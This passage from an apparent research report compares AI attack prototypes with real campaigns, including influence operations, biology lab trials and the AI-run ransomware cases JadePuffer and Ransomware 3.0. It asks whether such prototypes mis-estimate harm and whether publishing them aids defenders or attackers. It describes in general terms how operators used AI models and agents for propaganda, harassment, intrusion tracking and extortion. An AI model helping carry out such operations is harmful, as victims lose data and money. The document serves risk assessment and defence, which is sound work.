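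The prototypes did not capture how real operations distribute their posts or how many people they employ. In the Rybar case, the size of a post's audience seems to have depended more on which account published it than on whether AI was used. The Chinese operation against Japan's prime minister was part of an effort with hundreds of staff. The election test and Olejnik's propaganda factory had no working accounts and nobody to run them. IO Factory did simulate accounts and an audience, but in one set of runs its simulated citizens changed their opinions after most of the posts they rated. Hardly any of the real posts recorded for one Chinese unit drew much response.

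The prototypes also put more weight on polish than some propagandists do, as the traces of instructions left in Storm-1516's French articles show.

No AI-assisted biological attack is known, so the closest comparison for the prototypes is harmless laboratory work. The MIT class exercise produced outlines of plans, while in the Active Site trial few novices completed the core tasks, with or without AI. The two are only loosely comparable, because the class used 2023 chatbots to gather information and the trial used 2025 models to support practical work. The protein study is a closer match with its laboratory follow-up, in which some of the same researchers found that a correct predicted shape did not guarantee a working protein. In both comparisons, the prototype stopped at a plan or design, and the physical work proved much harder. Neither comparison measures how often an attacker would succeed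 at other steps, such as obtaining materials unnoticed or releasing a pathogen.

### Where prototypes gave too high an estimate

All of these comparisons rely on hindsight. Starting from a real attack and looking for the most similar prototype makes prototypes seem good at prediction. A fairer test would list every attack prototype published in a given year, including those no attacker ever imitated, write down what each implied about real attackers, and count how many of these predictions came true within, say, two years.

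The evidence that researchers' prototypes overestimate AI's help to attackers is strongest where the attackers' main difficulty is reaching an audience. Several campaigns by Russian and Chinese operators produced large amounts of acceptable text that few people saw. Most of this evidence comes from operations that OpenAI caught, though, and those it missed may have reached more people.

The evidence on hands-on skill comes from the two biology comparisons, neither of which involved an attacker. The overestimate could also shrink as models give more accurate advice, even if they can't do the physical work.

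The conclusion about payment is the weakest of the three and rests on a single pair, Ransomware 3.0 and JadePuffer. The operator lost the key in the first attack but within three weeks had a tool that preserved it, so this obstacle to payment was easy to remove. Many victims also refuse to pay, which is a more lasting obstacle. Murray and colleagues put the most likely share who pay at 30 per cent, but their estimate is for ordinary ransomware, and there is no comparable figure yet from an AI-run attack.

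### Where prototypes gave too low an estimate

An attack can do harm without earning anything, and a study of criminals' profits would miss that harm. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one production AI model costs between $75,000 and $500,000. Suppose each victim has no backups and loses $200,000 of data that nobody can restore, and 30 per cent pay a $50,000 ransom anyway. The criminal earns $15,000 per attack and each victim loses $215,000 on average, so an estimate based on criminal income would leave out 93 per cent of the harm. A victim with a recent backup would lose much less. This conclusion rests on JadePuffer alone, and it is limited because criminals who never get paid will tend to stop unless their attempts cost almost nothing or destruction is their aim.

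It is plausible that prototypes underestimate harm because attempts take little effort, but these pairs leave that largely untested. JadePuffer's 600 commands were steps within an operation, not attacks on 600 victims. The software company ManageEngine notes that Sysdig has not disclosed the number of victims, and advises treating JadePuffer as one operator with two known campaigns. The Rhysida affiliate scanned hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw and had no confirmed success. In the harm formula, even a huge number of attempts adds almost nothing if the chance of success is near zero. Ordinary scanning software could have made the same attempts, so the scan is also not clear evidence that AI increased N, the number of attempts. The affiliate's successes came from leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw in another program.

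Counts of ransomware victims do not reliably show whether attacks like JadePuffer's are becoming more common. NCC Group recorded 894 listings in July 2026, 22 per cent more than in June, but the rise may be unrelated to AI agents. Such counts usually come from the websites where gangs name their victims, and Sysdig found no such site for JadePuffer, so attacks like JadePuffer's could multiply without affecting the count.

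There is better evidence that researchers overlook uses of AI that attackers find. The Chinese operators used models in work that included harassing dissidents, DCWeekly used one to make unsuitable articles usable, and the Rhysida affiliate used an agent to keep track of the state of each intrusion. None of the corresponding prototypes tested these uses. These cases span two fields, though nobody has measured how much AI contributed in most of them. A new use adds to the harm only if it lets attackers do something they could not have done as well or as cheaply by other means.

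### Whether publishing a prototype changes what happens

A good prototype may prevent the attack it predicts by prompting people to improve their defences. But counting the absence of an attack as a success for the prototype requires evidence that it led to a particular defence and that this defence stopped real attempts. Without that evidence, the argument can't be proved wrong, because the prototype counts as a success whether or not the attack occurs.

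The protein study comes closest to showing that a prototype prevented attacks. It led the makers of screening software to patch their products before the study was published. There is no evidence that the patches have stopped an attacker, and few people seem to have tried to make malicious proteins. DNA companies that keep records of old orders could check by running the patched software on them. If it found disguised orders from before the patch and fewer afterwards, the prototype would probably have prevented some attacks. If it found none in either period, the patch would still be a sensible precaution, but there would be no evidence that it had stopped any attacks.

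Ransomware 3.0 offers no such evidence. JadePuffer entered through a flaw that the US government had listed in May 2025 as one attackers were already exploiting. A fix was available, but after more than a year of warnings about an actual danger, not everyone had installed it. The NYU prototype could hardly have helped, because it left out the break-in. Common security tools also did not recognise the ENCFORGE file when Sysdig analysed it. But ENCFORGE is a conventional program, so better defences against code that a model writes during an attack might not have caught it.

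Prototypes might also teach attackers. Sysdig draws no connection between JadePuffer and the NYU project, and the designs differ enough that direct copying seems unlikely. An operator could still have taken the general idea from publicity about the project, but the idea was already public because Anthropic had reported a criminal using Claude for extortion.

The most suggestive evidence that attackers learn from published work comes from a report on a real attack. On 1 July, Clark wrote publicly that JadePuffer had lost its encryption key, and by 20 July he was describing ENCFORGE, a new program from the same operator that fixed the problem. The operator may have read the report, but they may also have noticed the mistake themselves or started on the program earlier. ENCFORGE includes code for Windows and comes with a separate tool for making keys, which suggests more than a few days' work.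 A copy of ENCFORGE from before 1 July would show that the report did not prompt it.

Researchers can limit the risk of teaching attackers if they can first warn those able to fix the flaw, such as the few companies that make DNA screening software. A ransomware prototype that works with many models and writes new code each time has no single flaw to fix, so researchers can't give defenders the same head start.
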